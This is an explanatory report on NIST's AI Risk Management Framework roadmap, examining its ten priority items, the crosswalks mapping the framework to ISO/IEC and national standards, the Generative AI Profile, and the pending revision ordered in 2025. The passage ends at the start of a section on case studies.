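# The NIST Roadmap for the AI Risk Management Framework

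## What is the roadmap, and does it still stand?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance, but is not a regulator. On 26 January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. With it, NIST released the roadmap, a short web page listing ten priorities for further work.

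Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, followed by a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

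### The framework underneath

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing risk into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Map covers what a particular AI system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks found, which can mean switching the system off.

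The functions divide into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly states a result that the organisation should reach. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter with the full tables, NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and leaves organisations free to pick the subcategories that suit their resources.

Map 1.5 is a typical subcategory. Its full text is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A hospital that wanted software to sort X-rays would satisfy it by deciding how many missed fractures it could accept and writing the number down. NIST gives no method for choosing that number, yet other subcategories depend on it. Under Measure 2.6, for instance, the hospital would show that the risk remaining after all precautions stays within its tolerance. NIST concedes that where organisations cannot settle their tolerances,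 a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable".

Besides the functions, the framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should be safe, and it should be secure and resilient against attacks and mishaps. It should be accountable and transparent, so that people can find out about the system and who made the decisions behind it. It should be explainable and interpretable, so that they can learn how it reached a result and what the result means. Finally, it should protect privacy, and it should treat people fairly, which includes limiting harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in other ways. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy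 can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret.

Three more terms recur in the roadmap. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is the work of checking what an AI system does and whether it suits its purpose, from design through to daily operation. A profile adapts the AI RMF to one sector, technology or use, such as hiring. A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of the AI RMF to parts of another standard, so an organisation that already follows one can see how much of the other it has covered.

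NIST also publishes a Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. Like the framework, it is voluntary. According to NIST, the first complete version came out on 30 March 2023, and the agency planned to update it with readers' comments twice a year.

### The ten items

The table gives the items in NIST's order, with what the agency wrote about its own part in each.

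| | Item | What NIST said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment with international standards, and crosswalks to related standards | It "works across the government" and with industry to find gaps in AI standards, tracks chances to develop new ones, makes recommendations to other agencies and takes part in selected standards work. |
| 2 | Expanded TEVV | It "will work with the broader community" to develop tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standardised methods for evaluating risk and trustworthiness, with attention to the social setting as well as the software. |
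| 3 | Profiles of the AI RMF | Nothing specific. Organisations and individuals "are encouraged" to write profiles, for a sector such as lending, a technology such as large language models, or a comparison of current with desired practice. |
| 4 | Guidance on tradeoffs among trustworthiness characteristics | It "intends to investigate key concepts" and develop guidance with the broader community. |
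| 5 | Measuring the effectiveness of the AI RMF | It "will collaborate" with evaluation experts and users on methods to capture, evaluate and share what organisations learn. The results are to feed into revisions of the framework and the roadmap. |
| 6 | Case studies of the AI RMF in use | Nothing specific. Case studies would describe an organisation's experience, including the problems it met, the resources it needed and the time it took. |
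| 7 | Guidance on human factors and human-AI teaming | It "intends to investigate" how best to set up teams of people and AI systems so as to reduce harm. |
| 8 | Guidance on explainability and interpretability | It "has identified a need" to connect this field more directly to risk management. |
| 9 | Guidance on methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances | It "will work with the community to identify approaches" that organisations can use. |
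| 10 | Tutorials and other educational resources | It "will encourage" experts to write materials for different audiences and "will contribute its technical expertise". |

Much of this list follows from gaps that NIST had already admitted in the framework. Map 1.5 in the AI RMF covers setting and documenting risk tolerance, but the framework gives no method for doing so. NIST writes that analysis can show that a tradeoff exists but not how to handle it, because that depends on the values at stake in each setting. It also describes a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, which is the problem the roadmap's TEVV item addresses. An appendix on human-AI interaction calls for further study of whether people feel able, and have reason, to challenge an AI system's output. The roadmap's fate matters more than that of an ordinary wish list because it largely consists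 of things the framework needed and did not yet have.

### How much NIST committed itself to

NIST's introduction to the table describes the ten items as activities that "could be carried out" by NIST with other organisations, or by those organisations without NIST. The agency's involvement "will depend in part on resources available". No item has a deadline, a budget or a named office in charge. NIST cites the 2020 Act as its authority for the framework, but cites no law that obliges it to complete any of the ten priorities.

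The wording is firmer for some items in the Roadmap than for others. NIST uses "will" about its own work in four items (testing, effectiveness, risk tolerances and tutorials), but only to say that it will work with others, collaborate or encourage. The testing item comes closest to promising finished products, because it names the kinds of product. NIST only "intends to investigate" tradeoffs and human-AI teaming. For explainability, it identifies a need but states no action.

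The headings also describe more work than the text under them. Four headings contain the word "guidance", but the item on tradeoffs is the only one where NIST says it plans to develop any. Under human-AI teaming, NIST mentions only investigation, and under risk tolerances, only identifying approaches. The heading of the standards item calls for crosswalks, but the paragraph under it covers NIST's role as coordinator of federal standards work and doesn't mention them.

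In the January 2023 roadmap, NIST did not commit to producing profiles or case studies, but it published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. How firmly the roadmap worded an item is therefore a poor guide to what NIST later did.

One roadmap item, evaluating the framework's effectiveness, has firmer backing in the AI RMF itself. NIST states there that such evaluations "will be part of future NIST activities" and that it intends to share the results broadly. The only relevant date is also in the framework, where NIST says it expects to hold a review, with formal input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

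This caution is defensible, because an agency funded by yearly appropriations cannot promise work for years it has no money for, and consensus guidance depends on other people taking part. NIST also invited readers to send in their own "commitments to pursue Roadmap items". In the trade press, Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST’s ‘roadmap’ for AI risk management framework foresees extensive industry engagement* described the ten items as "potential areas for collaboration with industry".

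The roadmap is worded so cautiously that nobody can say NIST broke a commitment on any item. Read literally, it would let a trade association complete an item without NIST's involvement, and NIST could let an item lapse and cite a lack of resources. It is more useful to ask whether anyone produced what each item's heading describes, and then how much NIST contributed.

### A text that has not moved

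NIST wrote in 2023 that roadmap activities "will change as AI technologies and experience evolve", and the item on effectiveness refers to "future versions of this Roadmap". Readers can check whether the roadmap has changed by comparing two copies of the page.

The earlier copy is a printout of NIST's page from 1 August 2024. According to its footer, the page was created on 24 January 2023 and last updated on 14 March 2023. The later copy is the version on NIST's AI resource centre in July 2026. The ten items are worded identically in both, but the 2026 page has a reworded introductory line, a heading over the invitation to comment, and a notice at the top that the AI RMF is under revision. The March 2023 update may not have changed the wording either. The address of a graphic on the page carries the same date, so the update may only have added that graphic.

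The ten items have not changed since at least August 2024, and probably since March 2023. In that time, generative AI went from a novelty to a product with more than a billion users. Neither copy marks any item as finished, under way or abandoned. The item on profiles omits NIST's own generative AI profile.

The clearest sign of neglect is in the first item, which lists six international standards as examples for alignment, two of them as unfinished. "ISO/IEC DIS 42001" covers AI management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. DIS marks a draft that national standards bodies are still voting on. "ISO/IEC NP 42005" covers how to assess the impact of AI systems on people and society, and NP marks a proposal to start work on a standard. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind these standards, published 42001 in December 2023 and 42005 in May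 2025. The first was already more than seven months old when someone printed the page in August 2024. By July 2026 both entries were out of date, though they would have been easy to correct.

A reader who went to the roadmap in 2026 to learn which priorities were still open would have found them as they stood in early 2023. The out-of-date page does not prove that the work stopped, since agencies often do more than their websites show.

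### The framework under revision

NIST has not withdrawn the roadmap. In June 2026, the main page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed it as a companion document. But the framework is about to change, for reasons that have little to do with the roadmap's ten items.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policy instructions to federal agencies. The plan told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework. The notice, still in place in August 2026, adds that "a revised version is in progress" but gives no date. As of early December 2026, no revised draft appears to be public.

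How much text the instruction affects depends on how broadly NIST reads it. AI RMF 1.0 devotes a whole category, Govern 3, to diversity, equity and inclusion, giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk. An appendix also lists experts in these subjects among the people who should help design AI systems. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not seem to appear in the document. The closest it comes to climate change is Measure 2.12, on assessing the environmental impact of training and running AI models. NIST could keep that subcategory on a narrow reading of the instruction or delete it on a broad one.

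None of the ten roadmap items covers the three subjects, so NIST can follow the instruction without changing the items. But the instruction departs from the roadmap's plan for revising the framework. Under the item on effectiveness, NIST was to gather evidence from organisations that use the framework to inform the next version. The stated reason for the current revision is a political instruction. NIST may also be drawing on users' experience, but it doesn't mention this in its notices.

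The vocabulary around the framework is changing too. According to the National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" but leaves the legal definition unchanged. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*, and in November NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against "SI systems", though the retitled page's menu still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

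For organisations that already use the framework, the numbering may matter more than the name. Govern 3 has two subcategories: one recommends diverse teams, and the other, Govern 3.2, recommends clear roles in the human oversight of AI systems. Govern 3.2 is unrelated to workforce diversity and is the part of Govern closest to the roadmap's item on human-AI teaming. If NIST deletes the category, it will have to move Govern 3.2 or lose it, and every outside document that cites the subcategory by number will need correcting.

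## How has the framework been matched to other standards?

The roadmap's first item asks for alignment with international standards and crosswalks to them. Alignment means changing the text of the AI RMF or a standard so that the two agree, while a crosswalk maps one to the other without changing either. NIST has not changed the substance of the AI RMF since January 2023, so most of the visible results under this item are crosswalks.

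NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page had twelve entries in June 2026. Several came from INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, whose AI group represents the United States in the relevant ISO/IEC work.

| Date | Provider | What the provider matched to the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST | Final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management (now superseded) |
| January 2023 | NIST | OECD Recommendation on AI, proposed EU AI Act and two US policy documents |
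| April 2023 | BSA, a software trade association | BSA's own framework for trust in AI |
| October 2023 | NIST | AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework |
| December 2023 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley | The centre's taxonomy of trustworthiness |
| April 2024 | INCITS | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 |
| April and September 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (terminology, then concepts) |
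| December 2024 | TTA, a Korean standards association | Korea's guidebook for developing trustworthy AI |
| May 2025 | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore | AI Verify, matched to the Generative AI Profile |
| August 2025 | INCITS | ISO/IEC 42005 |
| August 2025 | INCITS | ISO/IEC 23894, as published |
| Undated | Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 |

NIST and INCITS provided three entries each, and six other organisations provided one each. Some entries list a single provider although the work was shared. NIST wrote the 2023 Singapore table with IMDA, and the titles of the two Japanese documents name both the US and Japanese institutes. NIST has not been the named provider of any entry since October 2023.

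Three of the six standards that NIST named in the roadmap have a crosswalk: 5338 (the life cycle of AI systems), 42001 and 42005. NIST provided none of these crosswalks. The list has none for 22989 (AI concepts and terms), 24028 (an overview of trustworthiness) or 38507 (what the use of AI means for an organisation's governance). The first two gaps probably matter little, since a glossary and an overview contain few requirements to match. A crosswalk for 38507 would have been more useful, because Govern accounts for 19 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

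The crosswalk for 5338 is also less detailed than its title suggests. Most of the matching in the document, which NIST lists under INCITS, consists of diagrams set side by side. The only clause-by-clause table covers 5339, a companion standard that the roadmap doesn't name. INCITS found no match in 5339 for two of the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics, safety and privacy.

### Measure 2.9 in the ISO/IEC 42001 table

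Microsoft's table is the most detailed of the ISO crosswalks. It also matters most, because auditors can certify a company against 42001, while NIST offers no certificate for the AI RMF. The version NIST hosts has one column for the 72 subcategories and one for the clauses of 42001. Microsoft found at least one clause for every subcategory but did not say why a clause matches or how much of the subcategory's outcome it covers.

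Measure 2.9 asks an organisation to explain, validate and document its AI model, and to interpret the system's output in context. Microsoft lists four clauses for it:

- B.7.5, on the origin of the data
- B.6.2.5, on deployment
- B.6.2.7, on technical documentation
- B.8.2, on documents and information for the system's users

A hospital that uses software to sort X-rays could meet all four clauses with a record of where the training images came from, a plan for putting the software into service, a technical file and a guide for its radiologists. These would document the model, and the guide might also help radiologists interpret a result, depending on what the hospital puts in it. But judging by their titles, none of the clauses requires anyone to explain the model, so the hospital could meet all four and still not know why the software flags one scan and passes another. The four clauses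 also leave out validation, even though 42001 has a clause on verification and validation (B.6.2.4) that Microsoft cites for Measure 2.5.

Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, is similar to Measure 2.9. Microsoft lists seven clauses for it, and none has "security" in its title.

The table also has clerical problems. Microsoft worked from the final draft of 42001 rather than the published standard. Standards seldom change much after that stage, so most of the numbers probably still hold, but some are paired with the wrong titles. B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in two rows but "Management review inputs", the title of clause 9.3.2, in the row for Govern 3.2. B.2.2 is "AI policy" in most places but "Customers", the title of B.10.4, in the row for Map 1.4. Govern 3.2 is about roles in human oversight, so the intended match was probably "AI roles and responsibilities". Map 1.4 is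 about business value, so the intended match could be either "AI policy" or "Customers".

NIST's review would not necessarily catch such mistakes. NIST says its staff check that a crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, is not an advertisement, and maps to a resource that is free to use online. They do not promise to check that it reflects the other document accurately. The requirement that the resource be free is puzzling, since ISO sells 42001 and anyone who wants to read more than the clause titles has to buy it.

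INCITS was more cautious with 42005, the standard on assessing an AI system's impact. In *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, it worked at the level of the AI RMF's 19 categories and left eight blank, including all four under Manage. An organisation that has followed 42005 can see from the blanks that it has assessed its system's effects but still has to decide what to do about them. INCITS also used a draft here, although ISO and IEC had published the final text three months before NIST listed the table.

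INCITS matched the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 only to the AI RMF's four functions, so its table doesn't show which clauses correspond to a single outcome such as Measure 2.9. The table is based on the published standard and replaces NIST's 2023 version, which used the final draft. The new table, on NIST's site, also notes that the standard's clause on communication and consultation has no counterpart in the AI RMF.

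### Singapore and Japan

AI Verify is a voluntary self-assessment kit. A company answers questions about its processes and runs software tests on its model, under eleven principles such as fairness and accountability. In their crosswalk, NIST (2023) and IMDA matched AI Verify's numbered processes to the AI RMF's 19 categories.

*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains how to read the crosswalk. The matches are not one-to-one. For example, accountability process 9.1.1 appears beside both Govern 4, on a culture that considers and communicates risk, and Govern 5, on engagement with the people involved in or affected by a system. A company that completes 9.1.1 has evidence for both categories but has finished neither, because each row also lists other processes. Where the table lists a whole section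 of AI Verify, every process in that section is relevant.

The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no equivalent testing software. FPF points out that companies can use the tests anyway. The explainability test gives information about the features in a model, and NIST's suggested actions for Measure 2.9 include explaining systems with methods such as feature importance. The test may therefore be the most useful part of AI Verify for that outcome.

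AI Verify did not cover generative AI in 2023. The later crosswalk, which NIST (2025) lists under IMDA's name, matches AI Verify to each of more than 200 suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile. It matches the first action under Measure 2.9 to an explainability process (2.2.1), which is a closer match than any in Microsoft's table. Other matches look generic, since IMDA gives the same accountability process (9.10.1) for 19 actions.

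AI Verify has also grown. Its accountability section runs to 9.5 in the 2023 crosswalk and to at least 9.12 in the 2025 one. A number in the 2023 crosswalk may no longer refer to the same process, but NIST's list does not mark that crosswalk as superseded.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* of September 2024 compares the AI RMF with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business by topic rather than clause by clause. Each row covers a topic from the AI RMF Playbook, lists the relevant AI RMF subcategories and sections of the Japanese guidelines, and comments on how the two compare. For 33 of the 39 topics, the whole comment is "No differences noted."

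A footnote explains that this means the two sides identified no major conceptual differences, and that it "does not imply that no differences are present". On risk tolerance, for example, the table lists seven AI RMF subcategories against a single section of a Japanese appendix and still notes no differences. Both governments may well think that a company should decide how much risk it will accept, but a company that has followed the Japanese text has not necessarily written that decision down, which Map 1.5 calls for.

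The six remaining topics are more useful because they show where a company has extra work to do. For example, the AI RMF emphasises procedures and responsibilities for retiring a system safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on telling stakeholders afterwards. Both documents warn of attacks, but only the AI RMF stresses red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Do crosswalks save anyone money?

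Supporters say that crosswalks save companies work. FPF quotes the aim of the Singapore crosswalk as harmonising frameworks "to reduce industry’s cost to meet multiple requirements". The saving is plausible because a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already has policies, assessments and technical files, and a crosswalk shows which of them bear on each AI RMF outcome. That reduces searching, and it may keep two departments from writing the same document.

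A company that uses a crosswalk still has to judge whether the documents are good enough. NIST states that listing a crosswalk implies neither endorsement of the other resource nor that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". This disclaimer has practical importance for Measure 2.9, where a company that treated Microsoft's row as proof of equivalence would save money mainly by skipping the explanation. Outside the government, West, Hubbard and Friedman of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify and found that the three complement one another. If this is right, a company that has followed one of them should expect a fair amount of work on the others.

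There is little evidence about how the crosswalks are used, and neither NIST nor the other providers appear to have published figures on how many organisations use them or what they save. Evidence on the impact of standards themselves is also limited. NIST says in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that most standards bodies do not track the impact of what they publish, and that sales and downloads are at best loose proxies. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust.

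People evidently want tables that match the framework to other standards, since they keep making their own. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a software security community, connects 51 weaknesses of generative AI to 25 frameworks, including NIST's. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) gives each match to the AI RMF a type, such as "subset of" or "intersects with", and a number for its strength. Microsoft's table would be much more useful with columns for type and strength, because readers could see at a glance that the clauses listed for Measure 2.9 only overlap with that measure.

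### Rows that the revision could unsettle

The pending revision of the AI RMF could put parts of several crosswalks out of date. Entries for Govern 3, on workforce diversity, are the most at risk. In the 2023 NIST and IMDA table, the Govern 3 row cites eight of AI Verify's eleven principles. Microsoft's table lists six clauses for Govern 3.2 alone. The Japanese document uses Govern 3.1 for its topic on diversity, and Govern 3.2 for human oversight and human-AI teaming. The 2025 Singapore crosswalk lists five actions under Govern 3.2.

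Map 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, could also change. Renumbering would cause more errors. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and moved the later categories up, every row for Govern 4, 5 and 6 would have the wrong number.

The least detailed tables would need the fewest changes if NIST deleted a category from the framework. INCITS matched ISO/IEC 23894 only to the framework's four functions, so deleting a category would not affect that table. In the INCITS table for ISO/IEC 42005, the Govern 3 row is already blank, so deleting that category would remove no matches.

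### Work on the standards themselves

In its 2024 plan, NIST prefers international consensus standards to crosswalks because they are more efficient and durable, but concedes that they are much slower to produce and that crosswalks will be useful in the meantime. The plan ranks topics by readiness. Terminology, testing methods and risk management are ready for standards, while explainability and human-AI interaction still need basic research. After a change of administration, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with only minor editorial updates. Besides its role as federal coordinator, NIST contributes to about fifteen international projects, according to its *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). These include guidance on applying 42001 and an amendment on generative AI to 22989, a standard for which NIST's list has no crosswalk. In March 2025, NIST added a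 pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it writes a full preliminary standard with public input and then hands it to a standards body. The pilot covers TEVV and the public documentation of AI models and datasets. NIST released the first draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. After the handover, NIST expects to have no more influence than "a typical contributor" to a national standards body, according to its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025).

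## Which profiles and case studies have been written?

NIST has finished one profile of the AI RMF, for generative AI, and has announced another for critical infrastructure. Other bodies have written several more. Published case studies are harder to find, although NIST called for them in the roadmap too.

### A working group, then a deadline

In June 2023, five months after the roadmap came out, the Commerce Department announced a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. NIST invited volunteers to sign up by 9 July and help write a generative AI profile. So NIST had planned the profile before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023.

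The order made the plan mandatory by giving the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST issued a draft for comment in April 2024 and released the final text on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the AI RMF, with the subtitle "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile". None of the roadmap's ten items had its own deadline, and the order's deadline probably explains much of the speed.

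NIST cut the suggested actions from more than 400 in the draft to 212 in the final text. It also reworked some of the risks. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* lists "Dangerous or violent recommendations" as one of the draft's risks. NIST widened this to "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" in the final version, but left the old name in a footnote.

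President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. This had little effect on the profile's standing. The profile was always voluntary, so companies had no duties under it that could lapse, and NIST has not withdrawn it. In June 2026 NIST still listed it on the framework's main page, without mentioning the order. The profile's text still cites the order as the reason it was written and uses the order's definition of generative AI.

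### Twelve risks and 212 actions

The first half of the profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement and hate, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm |
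| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental Impacts | Harm from the computing power that models need |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or grow attached to it |
| Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including organised disinformation |
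| Information Security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that a buyer cannot trace or check |

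NIST restricted the list to risks for which it saw evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative" risks from more advanced systems. Some of that evidence is now old. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on studies in which the language models of the time gave an attacker little help beyond what a search engine offers.

The second half lists the actions, grouped under 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Each action has an identifier based on its subcategory, so MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5. Each action also has tags for the risks it addresses. A company can start from a subcategory it is already working on, or pick a risk and collect the actions with that tag.

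Not every action suits every organisation. A company that buys a finished chatbot, for example, usually cannot examine the training data as the developer can. NIST acknowledges this, but it lists the relevant roles for each subcategory rather than for each action, so buyers have to work out which actions they can carry out.

### How the profile handles confabulation

Confabulation is what most people call hallucination. NIST defines it as a system generating and confidently presenting false content, and includes output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. It happens because language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence can be false. NIST gives the example of a hospital tool that makes an error when summarising patient records, which leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

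Eighteen actions carry the confabulation tag. Three of them show how a hospital might use the profile for such a tool:

- **GV-1.3-002** calls for minimum performance thresholds as part of the decision to release a system. The hospital might decide not to release the tool if more than one summary in 500 misstated a patient's medication.
- **MS-2.5-003** calls for checks on the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and afterwards. If a summary cited a blood test, someone would confirm that the test existed and showed what the summary claimed. NIST warns that models can invent citations, and even the reasoning behind an answer.
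- **MG-3.2-009** covers models that perform outside the organisation's limits. If errors rose above one in 500 after release, the hospital would retrain the model or stop using it.

The sequence makes sense, but NIST leaves the hardest decisions to the hospital. It doesn't suggest how many summaries to check, who is qualified to judge them, or how strict the threshold should be, so a hospital could follow the sequence with a threshold that allows an error in every tenth summary.

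This gap comes from writing one profile for everybody. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a use-case profile reflects the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". The Generative AI Profile isn't written for a particular user, so it can't reflect that user's risk tolerance. It works better as source material for an organisation's own profile than as a finished profile.

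The tags are also less reliable than they look. MP-2.3-003, which recommends fact-checking what a system generates, is among the profile's most direct responses to confabulation. But it and MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with known facts, have only the Information Integrity tag. None of the 39 actions under Map has the confabulation tag, so a hospital that searched for that tag would miss both actions.

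Some public commenters argued that calling this risk "hallucination" or "fabrication" attributes human characteristics to software, which is itself a risk because it can mislead users. NIST noted the objection in a footnote and kept "confabulation", the word it had used in the draft. That word is open to the same objection, since psychiatrists use it for patients who unknowingly fill gaps in their memory with invented events.

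### Why four subjects dominate

NIST says the actions mainly address four considerations because the working group limited itself to them:

- Governance covers policies, roles and oversight, including oversight of suppliers.
- Content provenance means recording where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, with watermarks or attached data, for example.
- Pre-deployment testing covers checks before release, including red teaming and trials with ordinary users.
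- Incident disclosure means recording and sharing what went wrong.

An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which the four emerged as themes from the group's consultations. Under either account, NIST did not choose them by ranking the twelve risks by severity.

The choice shows most clearly in the space given to provenance, which more than 30 actions mention, compared with the 18 tagged for confabulation. Provenance is useful against deepfakes, but a watermark on a patient summary would show only that a machine wrote it, not that it was right. Under MS-4.2-004, an organisation records each time a person overrides the system and investigates whether provenance was the problem, though a doctor who overrides a summary has more likely spotted a mistake in it.

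NIST warns that passing a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a system is reliable in that profession, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. It also wrote in 2024 that there were no formal channels for reporting incidents, and that public databases had ad hoc criteria for which incidents to track, in some cases the amount of press coverage.

The working group's limits also help explain why 23 subcategories have no actions. One of them is Map 1.5, on determining risk tolerance, which would have been the natural place to help the hospital choose its threshold. An action under Govern 1.3 recommends re-evaluating risk tolerances for generative AI but doesn't include a method. Map 3.5, on human oversight, also has no actions. NIST wrote that it might add the missing subcategories later, but as of June 2026 its main page still offered only the July 2024 version.

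### Risks that overlap with the AI Action Plan

Three of the twelve risks relate to the subjects that the AI Action Plan recommends removing from the AI RMF. Information Integrity covers misinformation. Harmful Bias or Homogenization overlaps with diversity, equity and inclusion, and Environmental Impacts includes carbon emissions. More than half of the 212 actions carry at least one of these three tags. About a third of all actions are tagged Information Integrity, but only four are tagged Environmental Impacts.

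A narrow edit would leave most of these actions unchanged. Many actions tagged Information Integrity deal with tracing content, and many tagged for bias describe ordinary performance tests, such as checking whether a system works less well in some languages. But a search for particular words would find more matches in the profile than in the AI RMF. In the profile, NIST uses "misinformation" several times and recommends demographically diverse red teams.

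The instruction names the AI RMF but not the profile, so NIST could leave the profile unchanged. But if NIST renumbered the AI RMF, both the profile's action identifiers and the crosswalks would be out of date.

### Critical infrastructure

NIST announced its next AI RMF profile on 7 April 2026 in a two-page note, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). The proposed profile is for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. It would cover both ordinary office computing and operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, valves and power lines.

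The profile would point operators to risk management practices, then help them tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system. Helping with that communication could fix a weakness of the Generative AI Profile, which leaves buyers to work out which actions are their responsibility.

The requirements also differ. Sheh and Stanley list explainability, the ability to fail safely, and deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The wording of a generative model's output is often partly random, so NIST could not reuse its 2024 actions unchanged. The note's first example is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself, within tested limits. Autonomous agents appear only once in the 2024 profile's actions, in a list of security threats.

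The note contains no suggested actions and no subcategory numbers, so it is too early to judge whether the profile will be more specific than the last one. Sheh and Stanley invite operators to send use cases and "points of pain", but give no date for a draft. In June 2026 NIST's main page for the framework still listed only the concept note.

### The Cyber AI Profile belongs to another framework

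NIST is also working on a Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), which adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's older guide to protecting computer systems, rather than the AI RMF. Both frameworks use the term "profile" and have a function called Govern, but the Cybersecurity Framework's other functions are Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

The subject matter differs too. ExecutiveGov lists three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. A hospital would use this profile if criminals used AI to write convincing emails to its staff, or tried to tamper with its summary tool. It would need the Generative AI Profile if the tool misstated a patient's medication with no attacker involved. NIST described the preliminary draft as a way to share the direction of the technical content and get reviewers' comments. The work doesn't count towards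 the roadmap's item on profiles, though it may well help AI users.

### Hiring, lending and criminal justice

In the roadmap, NIST named hiring, criminal justice and lending as sectors that could have profiles, and invited others to write them. It has listed no profiles of its own for these sectors. In a fact sheet published more than two years after the roadmap, NIST (2025) still encouraged readers to develop profiles, and gave hiring as an example.

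Hiring has the most published work. The Future of Privacy Forum worked with Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, on best practices for AI in the workplace. According to Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, these practices draw on the AI RMF and include governing, mapping, measuring and managing the tools that organisations use in important employment decisions. In September 2024 a project funded by the Labor Department published the AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, which also builds on the AI RMF and focuses on applicants with disabilities. Both cover much of what a hiring profile would.

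In February 2026 the Treasury Department released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's framework for financial firms in general rather than for lending alone. Criminal justice seems to be the least covered, with no equally prominent adaptation for police or courts.

Two other profiles cover subjects that the roadmap did not name. The State Department's July 2024 profile on AI and human rights suggests practices for governments and companies under the four functions, such as assessing a system's effects on human rights. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023, eight months before NIST's, and later revised it. The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of the largest models, and one of its high-priority steps is to set risk thresholds under Map 1.5, the subcategory that NIST's profile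 leaves out.

### Case studies

NIST wanted case studies to cover how effective the framework had been, as well as the problems, resources and time involved in using it. NIST now sends readers to a use-case page for examples.

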